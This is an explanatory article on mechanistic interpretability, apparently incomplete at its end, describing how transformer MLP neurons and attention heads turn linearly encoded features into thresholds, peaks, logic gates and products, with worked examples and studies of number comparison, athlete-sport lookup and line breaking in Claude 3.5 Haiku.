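# How transformers compute nonlinear functions from linear features: combining probes with the analysis of MLP neurons

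## Features as directions and neurons as functions

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It sends the vectors through a stack of layers that ends in a score for every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those layers compute. Researchers have repeatedly found that some properties of the text, such as the size of a number or the rudeness of a comment, lie along directions in the vectors, so a weighted sum of a vector's entries recovers them. But the model's output often depends on such a property in a way no weighted sum could produce. It may jump at a threshold, peak over a narrow range or repeat with a period. To explain this behaviour, researchers have to trace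 the property from the direction that represents it to the neurons that compute a nonlinear function of it.

### The residual stream

At each token position the model carries one running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Every layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward layer). Each part computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of the field, unroll this into a single sum:

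h_L = h_0 + Σ_ℓ (attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding and h_L is the stream after L layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes several consequences of this addition. The dot product of the stream with any fixed vector is a sum of one term per component that has written to the stream, so a researcher can see how much each component contributed. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative. The stream also has no preferred axes, since the model behaves the same if the stream is rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match. Coordinate 512 therefore has no special meaning, and it makes more sense to look for directions than to interpret single coordinates.

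The model normalises the stream before each block reads it. In the original design, this means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing by a single number does not change the direction, but that number varies from input to input. Both works fold the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, an approximation that is usually harmless but occasionally matters.

### What a neuron computes

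An MLP layer works on each token position separately. It has a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of hidden units, the neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

y = Σ_i σ(k_i·x + b_i) v_i

Here x is the normalised stream, and an overall bias vector is left out. Neuron i takes the dot product of x with its read direction k_i and adds a bias b_i to get its preactivation, which is a linear function of x. A fixed nonlinear function σ turns the preactivation into the neuron's activation, which scales the write direction v_i, and the layer adds the scaled vector to the stream. The simplest σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, a neuron with a preactivation of 3 adds 3v_i to the stream, and one with a preactivation of −3 adds nothing. σ is the only nonlinear step between x and the layer's output, so any threshold or curve that the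 layer contributes comes from σ.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed the best-known interpretation of this formula in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated k_i as a key that matches some pattern in the text and v_i as the value that the match retrieves. To test this idea, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the fragments. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and were more often topics in the higher layers, such as television shows.

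The evidence about the value vectors is weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each v_i into a ranking of next tokens and compared the top one with the token that actually followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In the upper layers, the two agreed up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but leaves most neurons without a readable prediction. A layer's output also blends the contributions of many neurons. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. Finally, the 25 strongest triggers show where a neuron's activation peaks but not how it rises, levels off or falls on the way there, which matters a good deal for nonlinear functions.

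Many newer models use a gated neuron instead. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families with this design, which goes by the name SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two read directions, a gate g_i and a linear input u_i, besides its write direction d_i:

y = Σ_i SiLU(g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

SiLU (or Swish) is a smoothed ReLU. It is nearly z for large positive z, nearly zero for large negative z, and slightly negative for z just below zero. If the gate reading is 3 and the input reading is 2, SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the neuron adds about 5.7 times d_i. If the input reading is −2 instead, the neuron subtracts the same amount. If the input reading stays at 2 but the gate reading is −3, the neuron adds almost nothing. So when the gate is open, the neuron computes roughly the product of two linear readings, with either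 sign, which an ordinary ReLU neuron cannot do alone.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared each neuron's three weight vectors in 12 models. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to write more of the direction they had read, while neurons in the last layers tended to remove it. They also point out that reversing the signs of both u_i and d_i leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of either one alone is meaningless.

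### What an attention head moves

MLP layers never look beyond their own token position. Moving information between positions is the job of attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. For a head at position t, looking back at positions s:

A(t,s) = softmax over s of (W_Q x_t)·(W_K x_s)/√d_head

output at t = Σ_s A(t,s) W_O W_V x_s

The first line is the query-key part. It compares a query from the current position with a key from that position and each earlier one, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The second line is the value-output part. It passes the content at each position through two matrices and sums the results using those weights. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two parts are separable, so where a head reads from is a separate question from what it carries over. When the weights A are held fixed,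 the head is a linear map, so its nonlinearity comes from how the weights depend on the text.

### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that a model encodes a property of its input, called a feature, as a direction in its activations. The feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends in that direction. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) give a compact formal version in which each concept has its own vector and the hidden state is the sum of these vectors. They also show that this version does not capture order. If each digit is a concept, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum, yet models distinguish them.

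A linear probe is the standard tool for finding such directions. It is a linear or logistic regression that predicts the property of interest from the activation vector h, using w·h + b for a number or Wh + b for a set of classes. Researchers fit it on labeled examples. If it predicts well on new examples, the property can be decoded linearly from h.

Researchers dispute how much of a model fits the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature does not contradict it. Lee and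 colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small transformer that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested a nonlinear code. Probes that classified them as "my disc" or "your disc" reached 99%, which showed that the model encoded the board linearly in those terms.

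### More features than dimensions

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. Its 28 MLP layers have about 530,000 neurons in total, all of which read from and write to this space. At most 3,584 directions in it can be mutually perpendicular, and a language model can presumably use many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature of strength 5 along one adds a false 0.5 to a reading of the other. When few features are active at once, the extra capacity is worth the interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if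 a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron, from earlier work on vision models, that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Superposition would explain this, because if features outnumber neurons, a neuron's read direction will overlap with several features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues changed the activation function of a language model to discourage polysemanticity. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, though some other features seemed to become harder to find. They called the result moderate evidence for superposition, which still seems about right. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise where features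 do not outnumber neurons. Whatever the cause, a neuron that computes a clear function on prompts about numbers may compute a quite different one on other text, such as a recipe.

### What a probe leaves unexplained

Suppose a model encodes a number n along one direction and must decide whether n is greater than 50. Any linear readout of that direction has the form a·n + c, so it changes by the same amount between 50 and 51 as between 10 and 11, but the correct answer changes only between 50 and 51. A probe fitted to n can describe the encoding perfectly, but its weights don't identify 50 as the threshold. Some later neurons must introduce the nonlinearity there.

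A probe trained to classify whether n is greater than 50 will score almost perfectly if the model encodes n linearly, because the classifier applies its own threshold at 50. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model has already computed the comparison.

The encoding can also be hard to determine. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Mistral-7B to predict the logarithm of a number. The probes explained over 99.8% of the variance on one dataset and 51% on a harder one. Other groups have disagreed about whether models store numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) traces the disagreement partly to method: measures of the overall geometry find compression, while probes succeed because the curve is close enough to straight over short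 ranges.

Linear methods can also miss the neurons that compute nonlinear functions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports strong tuning to number size in all 17 models it covers. Ranking neurons by linear correlation with the number placed only those whose activation rises or falls steadily at the top. The models also had neurons that peak at some middle value, which score badly on that measure however sharply they are tuned.

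For years, researchers who studied representations worked largely apart from those who studied computations. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when it identified many kinds of information in activations. The circuits programme, which traces how components pass information to one another, took shape from 2020, and its work on language models began with attention heads. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had "much less success" with MLP layers. Zhang and McCoy still describe the field's methods as being in "relative isolation".

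Two studies of how language models compare numbers each explained only part of the process. Hanna and colleagues (2023) mapped a detailed greater-than circuit in GPT-2, but could not show that the model's orderly number representations played a causal role in it. El-Shangiti and colleagues (2025) found a linear subspace that affected a model's comparisons, but did not explain how the model compares the values in it. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) linked the representation to the computation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using prompts that ask for the maximum of two two-digit numbers.

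The experiment used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures what changes. When activations from a run on the pair (60, 10) are patched into a run on (3, 10), the model answers 3, not 60. The patch therefore carried over the information that the first number is larger, not the number itself.

With this tool they found that the model encodes each number along a single direction, even though the numbers also trace a curve in the activations. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two encodings add up to a flat, two-dimensional map of the pair. A straight line across this map already separates the cases where the first number is larger, so a linear probe could read the answer here, but the model processes the map in two more steps. Six neurons in the layer-14 MLP respond to limited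 regions of the map, and some of them compare the numbers only within a certain range. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these responses into a comparison that holds over the whole range, and several of them write the result along one direction as a near-binary value. When Hindupur and colleagues froze the twelve neurons at their unpatched values, patching the map had much less effect on the answer.

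That is strong evidence that the route exists and carries the answer, but not that the model depends on it. The usual test for dependence is ablation, which sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) set arithmetic neurons to their averages because this disturbs the rest of the network less than setting them to zero. Ablation can still mislead, since other components sometimes make up for the missing part. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to change the answer, and only for ordered quantities and for finding a maximum.

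## How MLP neurons turn a linear reading into a nonlinear output

Suppose the stream holds one feature of strength z along a unit direction f, so that x = z f + r, where r stands for everything else. A neuron with read direction k and bias b then has the preactivation

k·x + b = (k·f) z + (k·r + b)

If r stays fixed, the neuron's pre-activation is a straight line in z. Its slope, w = k·f, depends on how well the neuron's read direction lines up with the feature. Its intercept, c = k·r + b, combines the bias with whatever else the neuron reads from the residual stream. ReLU flattens the part of the line below zero, which leaves a single bend at z = −c/w. With w = 1 and c = −3, for example, the neuron computes ReLU(z − 3), which is zero up to z = 3 and then rises by 1 for each unit of z. If w is negative, the neuron is active when z is below the bend.

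### Steps and peaks

A single hinge either rises or falls, but several neurons can write along the same direction, and then their outputs add. Two hinges make a step from 0 to 1:

step(z) = ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(z − 4)

The first neuron starts the rise at 3, and the second cancels it from 4 onwards. A third hinge turns the step into a peak at z = 4:

peak(z) = ReLU(z − 3) − 2 ReLU(z − 4) + ReLU(z − 5)

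| z | ReLU(z − 3) | step(z) | peak(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The coefficients 1, −2 and 1 are the neurons' write weights. The same method can test whether n is greater than 50, since ReLU(n − 50) − ReLU(n − 51) is 0 for every whole number up to 50 and 1 for every whole number above it. In practice, the model won't store n at this scale. If one unit of n takes up only 0.01 along the feature direction, the read weights have to be 100 times larger, and they magnify any interference by the same factor. A sharp threshold therefore needs a reading with little interference as well as large weights.

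In general, the layer's output along one direction is

y(z) = Σ_i v_i ReLU(w_i z + c_i)

Neuron i changes the slope of y by v_i |w_i| at its threshold, z = −c_i/w_i, and the slope is constant between thresholds. So y is a piecewise linear function of z with at most one knot per neuron. Conversely, N neurons can produce any continuous piecewise linear function of z with N knots, provided that a constant and a multiple of z can be added to their output. The bias supplies the constant. The skip connection carries z past the layer, so the multiple of z requires no neurons.

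The thresholds shift when r changes. If the neuron above also reads a second feature with weight 0.5, and that feature has strength 2, the bend moves from z = 3 to z = 2. A tuning curve plots a neuron's average activation against z over many contexts with different r, so it can look rounded even if the activation bends sharply in each context.

A ReLU neuron that reads z along one direction, with r fixed, can't peak at a middle value. But *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reported that some models have neurons that respond most to middle-sized numbers. Those neurons must either have a gate or read something richer than a straight number line, such as a curved encoding or the output of earlier neurons.

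### AND, XOR and other logic

Now take two features, a and b, that are each either 0 or 1. The neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, which makes it an AND gate. XOR, which is true if exactly one of the two is present, needs no further neurons:

a XOR b = a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

With one feature present, this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and with both, 2 − 2 = 0. The neuron contributes only the last term, since a and b reach later layers through the skip connection. A later component gets XOR by reading each feature with weight 1 and the neuron's write direction with weight −2, although no single neuron in the layer has XOR as its activation.

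One AND neuron is enough for any function of two binary features, because every such function has the form

c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃(a AND b)

The last coefficient measures how far the function departs from linearity. It equals f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, −2 for XOR and 0 for any linear function.

These gates work only if the readings are accurate. If each reading can be off by 0.1, the AND neuron outputs at most 0.2 when it should output 0 and at least 0.8 when it should output 1, so the two cases stay distinct. If the readings can be off by 0.3, the bounds become 0.6 and 0.4, and the cases can overlap. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two meanings of "linearly represented". In the weak sense, some direction puts every positive example above every negative one, however small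 the margin. In the strong sense, the reading is always within ε of the true 0 or 1. The paper proves that two features can be linearly represented in the weak sense and yet have an AND that no MLP layer can make linearly separable. So a probe with perfect accuracy does not guarantee that the next layer can compute with the feature, because that also depends on how much the probe's readings vary within each class.

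### Smooth activation functions

GELU is similar to SiLU, the smoothed ReLU in gated neurons. It multiplies the preactivation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Preactivation | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

GELU and SiLU round off ReLU's corner at zero, SiLU more than GELU, which matters for small preactivations. SiLU(a + b − 1) gives −0.27 with neither feature present, 0 with one and 0.73 with both, which is a poor approximation of AND. Multiplying the read weights and bias by 10 and dividing the write weight by 10 brings all three values to within 0.0001 of the ideal 0, 0 and 1. The size of the weights therefore controls how sharp the bends are, and the constructions with steps and peaks still work, but with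 rounded corners.

### Products

For binary features AND is already the product. For continuous values, a layer without gates can get a product from squares:

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4

ReLU neurons can only approximate a square. Four of them do it well for s between 0 and 4:

s² ≈ ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) + 2 ReLU(s − 3)

The sum is exact at whole numbers and at most 0.25 too high between them. Four mirror-image neurons cover negative s, so the two squares take sixteen neurons. The resulting product is off by at most 1/16 when a + b and a − b are between −4 and 4.

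SiLU's smooth corner helps here because the function has a squared term near zero. For small s, SiLU(s) + SiLU(−s) is close to s²/2. Four SiLU neurons that read a + b, −(a + b), a − b and −(a − b) can therefore approximate the product ab when a and b are small. For a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, they give about 0.115, and the true product is 0.12.

Gated neurons multiply directly. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes the gated layer as a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear readings, with SiLU applied to one of them. A single gated neuron computes SiLU(p)q, which is close to pq only when p is well above zero. A second neuron with both readings reversed removes the error, because

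SiLU(p)·q + SiLU(−p)·(−q) = pq

for all p and q. With p = 1 and q = 2, the two terms are about 1.46 and 0.54.

A gate also lets one neuron produce a peak. If the gate's input is 10(z − 3) and the linear input is (5 − z)/10, the neuron's output stays within 0.06 of zero for z below 3, peaks at about 1 at z = 4 and returns to zero at z = 5. Above 5 the output becomes increasingly negative, so other neurons have to cancel it unless z never exceeds 5.

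### Why the result is a linear feature again

A neuron's write direction is fixed, and only the strength of its output depends nonlinearly on x. If the two neurons of the step both write along d, together they add either 0 or d to the stream, apart from the short ramp between those values. A later layer can then read "z is large" with a dot product, just as this layer read z, so layers can build on each other's nonlinear outputs. In the comparison circuit that Hindupur and colleagues traced in Qwen, for example, the last neurons write a near-binary answer along one direction.

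XOR is a useful test of whether an MLP layer has computed a nonlinear function of a and b, because no linear classifier can compute XOR from separate readings of the two. If a linear probe for XOR fails before the layer and succeeds after it, the layer has made XOR linearly readable. AND is a weaker test because, as with the threshold at 50, a linear classifier can already separate a + b = 2 from smaller sums.

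### Many functions on few neurons

The constructions so far give each function its own neurons, so they soon require too many. A set of 1,000 binary features has 499,500 pairs, but a layer of Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 neurons, enough for one per pair among only 195 features. Because most features are absent from any given text, most of those neurons would be inactive at any one time. Computation in superposition uses this spare capacity by having each neuron contribute to many functions.

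Hänni and colleagues give a construction that computes all pairwise ANDs at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its features are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both features 4 and 17 gives their AND. If both features are present, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If feature 4 is present with feature 90 instead, only the neurons that also read feature 90 respond. If one in twenty does, the false reading is only 0.05, because the other neurons output 0 and bring down the average.

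They prove that the number of neurons this needs grows as a power of log m, where m is the number of features, if each feature has its own input coordinate, and roughly as √m if the features already overlap. The paper's abstract gives a weaker figure of m^(2/3). These results apply to very large m. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the log factor is about 25 billion for a million features. That is still less than the 500 billion pairs of features, but far more than the number of neurons in any real layer.

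Computing features also takes much more width than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gave the first lower bounds for computation in superposition. The number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its width, but if a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any list of ANDs that its weights specify, the list can't be much longer than the square of the width. As Shi and colleagues stress, a particular function may need less width, so the bound doesn't limit any one trained model.

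Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues' construction for deep networks inserts extra layers that push the readings back towards 0 and 1. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions perturbation experiments that point to feature-specific error correction in large language models.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND linearly readable. A successful probe for "a and b" after an MLP layer therefore does not show that training built the AND, or that later layers use it. Likewise, the layer in the XOR test above may have made XOR readable by accident.

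### What small trained networks learn

The evidence on whether training finds such solutions comes mostly from toy networks, and one of the first examples did not hold up. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, and it did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a flaw in the setup. The random embedding mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, and the network reduced its error by fitting this mixture. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

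Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then trained a version without the mixing. When trained with the usual squared error, it learned 50 of the 100 inputs and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. The best baseline without shared neurons had about 26 times the loss of this fourth-power model.

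In this network each input strongly activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To check that these sets identify the input, Shi and colleagues took the activations that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another. The network's strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tried. The outputs fall short of the correct values, with an average slope that they report as about 0.81, because shrinking all the outputs also reduces the leakage between inputs that share neurons.

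Training on pairwise ANDs gave a different design. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, used 100 binary inputs with three active at a time, 1,000 neurons, and a linear readout for every pair. Instead of reading a small subset of the inputs, each neuron reads all of them, with one of two weights that training assigns with no visible pattern. Typical values are 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, the groups respond as follows:

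| Inputs | Both weights 0.1 | Only the second negative | Only the first negative | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer groups, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces this noise. Every neuron contributes to all 4,950 ANDs. The network kept this design even when Newgas gave it enough neurons to use one for each pair. A different weighting of the same four groups gives OR, XOR or any other function of the two inputs, so the neurons' activations alone do not determine which function the network computes.

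### Looking up an athlete's sport

A language model also needs an AND to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Many people share the first name Michael or the surname Jordan, and the model should answer basketball for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without assuming it for Michael Duncan. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out how the neurons of a pretrained model do this. They narrowed the process down to five MLP layers, 2 to 6. The input is the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname, and the output is a linear representation of the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, these layers alone picked the right sport from three options 86% of the time.

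One neuron reading the raw sum can't be active for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but inactive for both Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Let M, J, T and D be what Michael, Jordan, Tim and Duncan add to its preactivation, with the bias shared among them. If the neuron is active for both athletes, M + J and T + D are positive. Their total, which equals (M + D) + (T + J), is then positive too, so the neuron must be active for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

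The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons do the computation together in a single step. Each neuron would respond to several athletes, with some false matches, and the correct facts would add up across neurons. The blog post *Computation in Superposition* gives a small example with eight athletes and six neurons. Each neuron reads the first names and surnames of four athletes and has a bias of −1, and each athlete activates three neurons. The network classifies a name as famous if the neurons' outputs add up to more than 2.5. "Peyton Manning" scores 3 and passes. "Peyton Ruth", which combines two athletes' names, activates only two neurons and fails with a score of 2. A version for 64 athletes would need only twelve neurons.

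In the post's experiment, a six-neuron network trained on the task used this method only in part. Other neurons worked in pairs, giving each first name a score and its matching surname the opposite score, so that the scores summed to zero only for real names. One such pair can handle any number of athletes, provided no two share a first name or surname. But the pair's output shows only whether a name is famous, not whose it is, so later layers couldn't use it to look up a sport.

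The single-step hypothesis failed three tests in the language model. Cutting the paths between layers hurt performance, especially the paths from layer 2, which suggests that the neurons do not all work directly from the name. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another, except between his draft year and an Olympic year. If the neurons recognised a person and then wrote out everything known about him, the same neurons should have mattered for every fact.

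The third test measured how much of the AND came from each neuron's own nonlinearity, using the coefficient c₃ from above, which the team calls non-linear excess. They compared c₃ before and after GELU to separate neurons that compute an AND from those that only amplify one. Neurons acting directly on the output accounted for a median of only 23% of the total. The team warned that this calculation involved many subjective choices, but it agrees with the other two tests in suggesting that most of the AND passes through an intermediate step.

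They then considered a two-stage process in which early layers scramble each full name into a representation unrelated to those of other names, and later layers look the result up. If the scrambling did not depend on the facts the model had learned, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance until the lookup. Instead, its accuracy started at 50%, against a chance rate of 33%, and rose fairly smoothly, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLP layers did break up the additive structure of the names, though. On a scale from 0 (fully additive) to 1 (no additive structure left), their outputs reached 0.6 to 0.7, against 0.2 to 0.4 for layers with random weights. A mixture of scrambling and lookup fits these results, but the team admitted that it would fit almost anything. They judged that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup.

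One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, was fairly interpretable. Its activation separated baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 89% (chance is 50%), and replacing that activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron's read and write directions had a cosine similarity of 0.46, so it partly amplified baseball information already in the residual stream. But removing the baseball directions from its input lowered its AUC only to 83%, so it did more than amplify.

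### Limits of studying one neuron at a time

In the six-neuron example, a neuron that reads four first names and four surnames responds equally to all 16 combinations, of which only four are real athletes. A researcher who collected its strongest inputs from ordinary text would see those four and might call it a neuron for unrelated sports stars. The researcher would not see the 12 false matches, or that they do no harm because no false name activates a third neuron. The function the network computes depends on how the neurons overlap and on the threshold.

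Ablation has a related problem, because its effect on the answers depends on how much redundancy the network has. Zeroing one neuron in the example takes a vote away from four athletes, and all four drop below the threshold because each had only just enough votes. In a network with more redundancy, the same ablation might change no answers at all. The Google DeepMind team saw this when they cut paths between layers. The model's loss changed much more than its accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips. Loss is therefore the better measure for shared computations. Even so, ablating one neuron in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's 50-neuron network would slightly weaken about eleven outputs without showing which other neurons helped produce them.

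An alternative approach from 2025, combinatorial interpretability, looks for groups of neurons. It treats the set of neurons that a feature uses as the feature's code and tries to find these codes in the weights, without running the network on any text. Inputs that must be combined share a code, so they reach the same neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and others identified this kind of routing from the signs of the weights in two-layer networks trained on AND formulas. Those networks were small, and the researchers knew which formulas to expect. In a language model, they would first have to find which features a layer combines.

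## How attention turns linear readings into nonlinear outputs

Attention heads, like MLP neurons, are a source of nonlinearity in a transformer. A head's output is linear in the normalised activations at its source positions only while its attention weights stay fixed. If these weights hardly change between inputs, as in some small models trained on modular addition, the head can only average, and the nonlinearity has to come from the MLP layer. Usually the weights do vary with the text, and this dependence is nonlinear because of both the query-key product and the softmax.

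### Softmax as a switch

Suppose the current position holds a feature of strength z, and the head can attend to (put weight on) two earlier positions. The query passes on z, and the keys multiply it by 2 at the first position and by −2 at the second. The scores are 2z and −2z, a difference of 4z, so the weight on the first position is

e^(2z)/(e^(2z) + e^(−2z)) = 1/(1 + e^(−4z))

| z | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
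|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first position | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

Let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors that the head would carry over from the two positions. If the head puts weight w on the first position, its output is v₂ + w(v₁ − v₂). This output lies on the line between v₂ and v₁, and its position on that line is a logistic function of z, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The head has therefore turned a linear feature in the query into a soft threshold, which an MLP layer would need two ReLU neurons to produce. Larger keys make the threshold sharper, and adding a constant to one score moves it. For example, if the scores differ by 4(z − 3), the threshold is at z = 3.

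With three positions, one head can produce a peak, which a ReLU neuron that reads z along one direction can't do. Suppose the scores are −8z − 4, 0 and 8z − 4, all linear in z. The weight on the middle position is 0.965 at z = 0 but only 0.018 at z = 1 or z = −1, because one of the outer scores has risen to 4.

### Comparing two positions

The key can also depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues multiply the query and key matrices into a single matrix, which pairs directions at the current position with directions at the earlier one. If the current position has value a along one direction and the earlier position has value b along another, the attention score can contain a multiple of ab.

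That product is nonlinear, but it is no good for checking whether a and b are equal. With b = 50 the score is proportional to 50a, which goes on rising after a passes 50. A circular code solves this problem. Suppose the model encodes n as a Fourier feature, a pair of directions that hold

u(n) = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

for some period T. Turning the circle by a fixed angle is a linear operation, so the query matrix can turn u(a) into u(a + δ). The dot product with the key u(b) is then

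cos(2π(a + δ)/T) cos(2πb/T) + sin(2π(a + δ)/T) sin(2πb/T) = cos(2π(b − a − δ)/T)

by the formula for the cosine of a difference. The score depends only on b − a and is highest when b is δ more than a, whatever the two numbers are (as long as they span less than one period). Two linear readings and a dot product have given a function with a peak at a chosen difference.

With one long period the peak is broad. Adding pairs with shorter periods narrows it:

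| Distance of b − a from δ | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, T = 200 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.59 | −1 |
| Average of three pairs, T = 200, 100 and 66.7 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 | 0.02 | −0.33 |

The three pairs take up six dimensions. Their average dips, recovers a little and dips again, a pattern known as ringing. The softmax makes the ringing mostly harmless. If the head scales these scores by 20, a miss of 10 already reduces the position's share relative to the others by a factor of about 77, and the small rebound at 70 has almost no effect.

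### Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found heads that make this kind of comparison in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. The input doesn't include the line width or the number of characters in each token.

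In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the correct prediction is a newline. In a matching prompt about element 50, adding a space and "tin" brings the line to only 46, so the word fits. To test more broadly, they removed the newlines from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

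A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last newline with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the model represents this count along several directions rather than one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the averages vary most. Six directions were needed to capture 95% of the variance. Within these six dimensions, the averages follow a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three.

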